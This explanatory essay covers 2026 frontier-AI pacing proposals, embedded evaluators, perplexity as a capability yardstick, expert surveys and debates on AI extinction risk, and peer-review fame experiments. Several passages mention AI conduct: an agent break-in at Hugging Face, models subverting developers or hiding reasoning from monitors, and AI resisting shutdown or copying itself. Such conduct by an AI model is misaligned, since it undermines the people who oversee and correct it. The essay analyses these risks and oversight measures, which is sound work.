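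Amodei (2026) published his outline for a federal law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, after Anthropic's own draft bill had leaked and drawn heavy criticism. The outline listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development generally. The speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

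Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it grossly inadequate. He compares the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. On that assumption, a voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days in total, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so the legal wait might provide roughly the time he wanted, but the voluntary one would not. These totals are upper limits,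 because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

In Amodei's defence, he called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. A company that waits alone also risks falling behind one that doesn't. At the same time, Anthropic accepted a larger delay, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

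### Have the evaluators started work?

Anthropic has adopted embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

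*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's six-member team has company computers and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it can remove confidential details. In the first public test of this arrangement, on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

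METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check much of the reasoning, so they must rely on METR's reputation. In this respect, embedded evaluation moves the credibility problem from the company to the evaluator. That is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from a favourable answer, which is why Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and be financially independent of it.

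The OpenAI agreements, signed by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, are narrower. OpenAI gives each organisation the material needed for its particular evaluation, including model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. An assessor with this kind of access may have to ask before looking into something unexpected, which one with an employee's general access could do without asking.

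Apollo, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during the company's internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The rules for information from conversations are stricter. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

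METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomed all four choices but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

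Embedded access addresses a weakness in older safety tests, in which outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

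### Why rivals agreed within days

Coxon and Hubinger were less famous than Hinton and Musk, but they had credibility because they knew the labs from the inside. Coxon also had less to gain than Leike, who had joined a competitor after criticising OpenAI.

The dates suggest that Coxon's resignation affected when Amodei published his essay. If, without the resignation, the essay was equally likely to appear on any day of a 90-day period, it had about a 4 percent chance of appearing in the four days after Coxon resigned. If the resignation prompted publication, the chance might be 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 18, which is fairly strong evidence.

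But Coxon and Amodei worked at the same company and could see the same acceleration, which might have led Coxon to resign and Amodei to write at about the same time. If this raises the chance of a coincidence to 20 percent, the ratio falls to 4. Even if the resignation affected the date, four days is very little time to devise a three-step plan and commit a company to it. METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so embedding its staff extended an existing relationship.

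The Hugging Face incident explains the content of the proposals better than their timing. Amodei devoted much of his case to it and chose a measure that would let outsiders see problems during training. But the incident happened in July, and the sudden agreement came in September. Most likely the incident and the faster progress had already persuaded Amodei, and the resignation made it awkward for him and Altman to stay quiet any longer.

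Upcoming share sales gave both companies a reason to look responsible. According to a photograph caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. A promise of outside evaluation could reassure investors worried about lawsuits and accidents without reducing revenue much. This reason applies less to OpenAI, which said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

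Investors did not seem alarmed by a modest slowdown. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay. One morning's price can't show why people bought, but it gives no sign that they thought the measures were expensive.

The best explanation for why the rivals chose evaluators in particular is that companies give up little by accepting them. A team of six is tiny compared with a frontier lab, and its members can't stop a release, unlike the safety team for which Amodei reportedly wanted a veto in 2020. The company gives up some secrecy but keeps control. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legal outline, which supports this explanation because he proposed the longer wait only as a rule that would bind everyone.

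The burden a proposal imposes can't be the whole explanation, however. Evaluators would have been no more of a burden a year earlier, and OpenAI may have made a real sacrifice. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Outsiders have only the company's account of how much the pause hurt its competitive position.

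Personal rivalry did not prevent agreement and may even have helped, since Altman would have been embarrassed to refuse an easy safety measure that Amodei had just adopted. Amodei calls this effect a "race to the top". OpenAI's weaker terms in November suggest that the pressure eased once people were comparing contracts rather than promises.

### What perplexity measures

A slowdown needs some measure of how capable a model is. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs could raise the limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman's statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the aim as keeping humanity in control of its own future.

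Pachocki had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N])

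Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which researchers usually track. Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

For an invented example, take a text of four tokens and two models.

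| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Third token | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fourth token | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Loss | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity | 2.24 | 1.58 |

OpenAI tests its models on internal code, which it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent, which looks like a small change for such a large difference in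 ability.

Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Nobody has yet agreed on what the limits or milestones should be.

### The case for and against the yardstick

The main attraction of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. Better methods let companies build stronger models with the same amount of computation, so a limit on computation, like the one in SB 53, would become outdated more easily.

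Labs also measure loss already. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a comment from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came after pretraining. If labs agreed to cap loss alone, Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Mowshowitz points to the same gap in OpenAI's own figures, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite being almost three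 years apart.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov used reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a perplexity cap would not prevent. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the frontier gained 10 points a year, models under a cap would still gain about 5, so a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to the leading labs, which would look harder for other improvements under a cap. A real cap could therefore slow progress less than his estimate suggests.

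The scores of different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 200, so its loss is 1.125 per token, which looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still be testing on different code.

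Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic problem, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If so, a limit of 0.70 might come just before a dangerous ability appears or well after it. Setting a safe limit requires predicting where the next ability will appear, and Pachocki's figures can only show where known abilities appeared.

Given these objections, perplexity is a poor basis for a limit by itself but useful alongside other measurements. Pachocki mentioned other measurements too, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it might seem. Evaluators who work with several labs, as METR does, could score every model on the same secret text and separately test what it can do after reinforcement learning. The remaining disagreement would then be about where to set the limit, which is partly a political question.

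The exchange's one concrete result was that OpenAI and Anthropic both published their figures within twelve days. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where the company stood. Kaplan then published Anthropic's and wrote that he was "responding in kind", which is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that OpenAI's disclosure influenced Anthropic's. The limits that the figures were meant to support are still only proposals.

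### Should competitors judge each other?

Musk's claim that competitors can judge a model better than officials can is partly right. People at rival labs have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise and know which weaknesses to look for. Kaplan quickly identified the main gaps in Pachocki's yardstick. A regulator without experienced staff might have accepted a falling loss curve as a complete measure or dismissed it as meaningless.

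Competing labs have a conflict of interest when they review each other's models. A lab could exaggerate a danger to delay a rival's release, or go easy on a rival that will soon review the lab's own model. The reviewing lab would also see secrets it could copy. Musk has a particular conflict of interest because he owns an AI company and has sued OpenAI.

How much risk to accept remains a political question. Competitors could submit evidence, independent evaluators could check it, and officials could make the decision. If officials currently know too little to judge a model, that is a reason to consult companies, but also to hire people with the relevant skills, as Britain set out to do with its AI Safety Institute.

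### Control by a few firms

Nadella's objection is strongest against standards that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. A few companies could choose limits that suit their own models, or require tests that only large firms can afford. Altman and Brockman also value competition as a protection against concentrated power, but they name no outside verifier or government overseer in their proposal. Coxon started from a similar worry about private companies deciding alone, but concluded that both labs were acting irresponsibly. Nadella's company, by contrast, is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to AI models itself.

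The objection applies less well to a cap on the most capable models. A cap would hold back the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, so it could make the industry less concentrated. Embedded evaluators also give the labs little additional power over others. Whether a limit protects the leading firms depends largely on who sets it and who can change it, and the November proposals leave both questions open.

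## Surveys and structured debates among AI experts

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the main AI companies moved closer together in what they said about slowing down, but the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, remained divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won it for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, so technical expertise can't explain why Hinton and Bengio fear human extinction and LeCun doesn't. Surveys of less famous researchers give some idea of how common each view is.

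### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent risk of AI killing everyone within a few decades, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. One of his reasons, quoted by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, is that an AI system pursuing some other goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* that he told the BBC in September that 10 percent seemed a reasonable guess, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. In November he saw "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* describes him as firmly in favour of slowing down.

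*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Bengio's estimate of 20 percent in a list of experts' figures. In October 2026 he and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who wanted an international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities. It would also keep a log of cases in which containment failed. CBS News quoted his most recent warning, in November, in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

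LeCun's figure in the same list is below 0.01 percent. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he calls Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and says that many people in AI safety have an agenda. On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that a system able to dominate humanity couldn't appear suddenly because AI improves gradually in many separate areas. He also opposed slowing development.

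LeCun and Bengio both have a stake in this dispute. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to today's language models, so he benefits if people think those models are limited. Bengio runs a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and donors are more likely to support it if they are worried about AI.

The laureates still disagreed after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hinton told The Guardian that rogue agents that talk to each other were once dismissed as science fiction, "and it's all happened". LeCun accepts that the break-in happened but blames the engineers, whose test environments he called "leaky and horribly designed". People who accept that an accident happened can still disagree about what caused it and whether a worse one will follow.

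### Field's survey of 111 experts

To find out what lies behind such differences, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10 percent (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

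Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters:

- *AI as a controllable tool.* Future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated.
- *AI as an uncontrollable agent.* Advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

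Statements form a cluster here if people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. Many respondents gave mixed answers, so the clusters don't divide everyone into two camps. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each of five statements, then each profession's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
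|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AI as good as the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

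The first row is the survey's best-known result, which Field's abstract gives as 78 percent. It supports Hinton and Bengio less than it appears to, because a researcher can want colleagues to watch for catastrophes and still think that Hinton exaggerates. Since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, if the same people answered both questions.

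The averages for safety researchers need even more caution. Each is a whole number of sevenths (4.71 is 33/7, for example), so they probably come from just seven people.

### Did the worried experts know more?

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. A system told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. Both might therefore resist being switched off, even though nobody gave them a desire to survive. Hinton's warning about subgoals is a version of this argument.

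In Field's detailed results, 21 percent of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Many researchers had evidently met the term without studying it. Field's abstract contains the more striking claim that only 21 percent had heard of the concept.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared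 with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. That may be true of some respondents, but worry could equally lead people to read the literature, and safety researchers learn its terms as part of their job. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also a poor measure of knowing the idea, because 51 percent of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge. LeCun certainly knows the argument, since he debated it publicly with Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2019 and rejected it.

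The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

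### The AI Impacts surveys

Larger samples are better for estimating how common each view is. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey, which researchers were still using as their standard of comparison in March 2026.

In response to one question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but the mean was much higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending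 on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

If these answers are representative, LeCun is the outlier among the three laureates. His figure is at least 500 times lower than the median. Hinton and Bengio are above the median, but a large minority of researchers gave figures close to theirs or higher.

Critics complain that a survey about AI's future attracts people who already worry about it. This could matter a good deal, because only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* is an extreme example of self-selection. The event was about existential risk, and the audience's median answer to a version of the same question beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent. Grace and her colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by paying respondents and limiting what the invitation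 said about the questions.

The critics' argument depends on how much more likely worried researchers were to reply to the survey. Suppose that 25 percent of all researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, at 24 percent compared with 12 percent. The overall response rate is then 15 percent, and the worried group makes up 40 percent of the replies. If the true share were only 5 percent, worried researchers would have to be almost 13 times as likely to reply to produce the same result. The complaint is a good reason to lower the estimate, but worried researchers would be a fringe group only if the selection were very strong.

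The wording of survey questions is a separate problem. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5 percent because zero seems arrogant. Answers also become outdated quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 figures may not reflect what researchers think after the incidents of 2026.

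### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged their views. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, tested whether sustained argument would change people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023.

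Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists in relevant subjects. The concerned participants were all specialists. The researchers found them through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study. For eight weeks participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

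| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

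The gap between the groups narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. They thought the warnings might be working, so the drop was not mainly due to the sceptics' arguments.

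Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. They agreed that very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. Neither assumption is silly, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them.

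### Why the next few years may not settle it

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

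This looks disappointing, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

Take an invented pair who both think there is a 40 percent chance that evaluators will find these abilities.

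| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 34% | 2.2% | 31.8 points |
| If they don't | 19% | 0.2% | 18.8 points |

Both people would change their minds considerably, but the expected gap is 0.4 × 31.8 + 0.6 × 18.8, or 24 points, the same as now. When two people give a crux the same odds, they can't expect its answer to bring them closer in percentage points. The expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about the crux itself. If the concerned person thought the finding 60 percent likely and the sceptic thought it 20 percent likely, for example, the answer would surprise one of them and the expected gap could shrink.

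In an earlier FRI tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term but disagreed about extinction. Because their short-term forecasts were often similar, evidence from the next few years is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started with identical beliefs, each knows the other's estimate, and each knows that the other is rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice, and the FRI participants plainly didn't satisfy it.

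Scholars in other fields have had mixed results from working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. So participants in the AI debate may not be unusually stubborn.

The FRI study, also published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is limited because it had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics weren't AI researchers. But its published quotations are anonymous, so participants had less reputation at stake than LeCun or Hinton does in an interview. They still didn't converge, which suggests that this disagreement can persist without fame or personal rivalry.

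### The Munk Debate

The laureates debated the question before a live audience on 22 June 2023 at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

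The swing is too small to mean much. The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. With 300 replies, the margin of error would be more than five points even if the respondents were a random sample of the audience, and they may have differed from those who didn't reply. Many people may have switched in each direction and left only a small net change, but there is no evidence that the debate changed the audience's views much.

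LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, sided firmly with Bengio and Tegmark but thought LeCun had come across well, perhaps because Mitchell's more dismissive position made his look moderate. Von Wendt also listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. A comment posted under Bengio's name explained that the figure came from a show of hands at a workshop and was for the arrival of superhuman AI rather than existential risk.

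### Making policy without agreement

A government that waits for experts to agree on whether AI could cause extinction may not act until a catastrophe has settled the question. Conversely, the prohibition that signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence want could become permanent if argument can't produce consensus.

However, some measures make sense across a wide range of estimates. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, r the share of that risk a measure removes, L the loss from a catastrophe, and C the measure's cost. On a simple cost-benefit test, the measure is worth having if p × r × L exceeds C. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, officials value each life at $1 million, and the measure removes 1 percent of the risk.

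| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Value of the measure | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (the asteroid figure) | $800,000 | No | No |
| 0.01% | $8 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.12% (FRI sceptics) | $96 billion | Yes | No |
| 5% (AI Impacts median) | $4 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 20% (FRI concerned group) | $16 trillion | Yes | Yes |

On these assumptions, nearly everyone should accept a billion-dollar testing programme, while whether a trillion-dollar slowdown is worthwhile depends on who is right. One sceptic in the FRI study went further, thinking the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. That view holds for cheap measures but not for all expensive ones.

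The weak point in this calculation is r. A sceptic could reply that testing removes none of the risk, or that a slowdown would cause its own harms. People who disagree about the danger will often disagree about the remedy too. Multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

Officials also have to decide how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) focuses on what chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth.

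A single probability may be the wrong thing to ask experts for. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, and quoting one number would hide how little anyone knows. The lower figure, called belief, is what the evidence supports, and the higher one, called plausibility, is what the evidence can't rule out. This approach fits Hinton's insistence that the danger is real and that nobody can calculate it.

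A more practical response is to agree in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears. The FRI sceptics gave little weight to theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Both sides should therefore find it easier to accept a rule that a lab must stop using a model internally if evaluators find that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics expect such a rule to apply rarely or never, so it seems to them to impose little burden, while those who are concerned get protection if a model does have these abilities.

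Such a rule needs a precise trigger and someone outside the lab to judge whether a model has met it. Otherwise the lab can accept the facts and blame the test environment, as LeCun did in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The rule would also come too late if the first clear demonstration were itself a catastrophe.

Surveys of researchers can help officials draft AI safety rules, but even a perfectly representative survey couldn't show whether researchers' views affected a law. In the debate over SB 1047, politicians on each side cited a few famous scientists who agreed with them, and they could have done the same whatever other researchers thought.

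## Experiments on status, endorsement and visible disagreement

Politicians can choose which scientists to cite, so it is hard to tell how much influence the famous names have. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by randomly changing the name on a paper, or adding a quotation from a dissenter, and leaving everything else the same. Any difference in people's answers then probably comes from that change. Few of these experiments concern AI policy, and most of the evidence comes from journal reviewers and members of the public.

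### A Nobel laureate and an unknown

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the largest measured effects of fame. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a research associate. Google Scholar listed about 54,000 citations of Smith's work and 42 of Inoua's. The two worked at the same institute, so reviewers couldn't be responding to a more prestigious employer.

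Among researchers who replied, 38.5 percent accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The gap between the last two figures is too small to count as a real difference.

For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues used only reviewers whose invitation named no author, so that Smith's name couldn't attract a different kind of reviewer. Each reviewer then received the same manuscript with one of the two names on it or no name.

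| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the paper's conclusions better than those who didn't. Reviewers should judge this from the manuscript itself, even if they might reasonably expect good work from a laureate. They probably weren't trying to flatter Smith, because Smith never learned who they were.

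Smith's name raised acceptance of the invitation to review by 8 percentage points and cut rejections of the paper by 26 points, so it did more to get the paper approved than to get it read. This fits poorly with the prediction that fame does more to get a proposal endorsed than to get it carried out, although a reviewer gives up nothing by recommending a paper.

### How much ordinary fame is worth

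One paper by one laureate can't show how much fame usually helps. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of a milder kind of fame on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. For most papers, two reviewers could see the authors' names and two couldn't. An author counted as famous after publishing at least 100 papers, including three at earlier editions of the conference.

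Tomkins and colleagues found that when reviewers could see names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, after adjusting for quality as judged by reviewers who couldn't see names. This would raise a 30 percent chance of a positive review to about 41 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.5, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. By a similar calculation, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, compared with no name.

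Having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook also multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 2.10. If legislators react the same way, they may give an engineer from a frontier lab extra credit for the lab's name, regardless of what the engineer knows about safety.

The trial has some weaknesses. Reviewers bid for papers, and those who could see names favoured top institutions, so the same paper may have had different kinds of reviewers in the two groups. *The role of author identities in peer review* also refers to published concerns about the design and methods. The organisers ended the experiment before the final decisions so that it wouldn't affect a paper's chances, which means the trial can't show how many papers would have been accepted because of their authors' fame.

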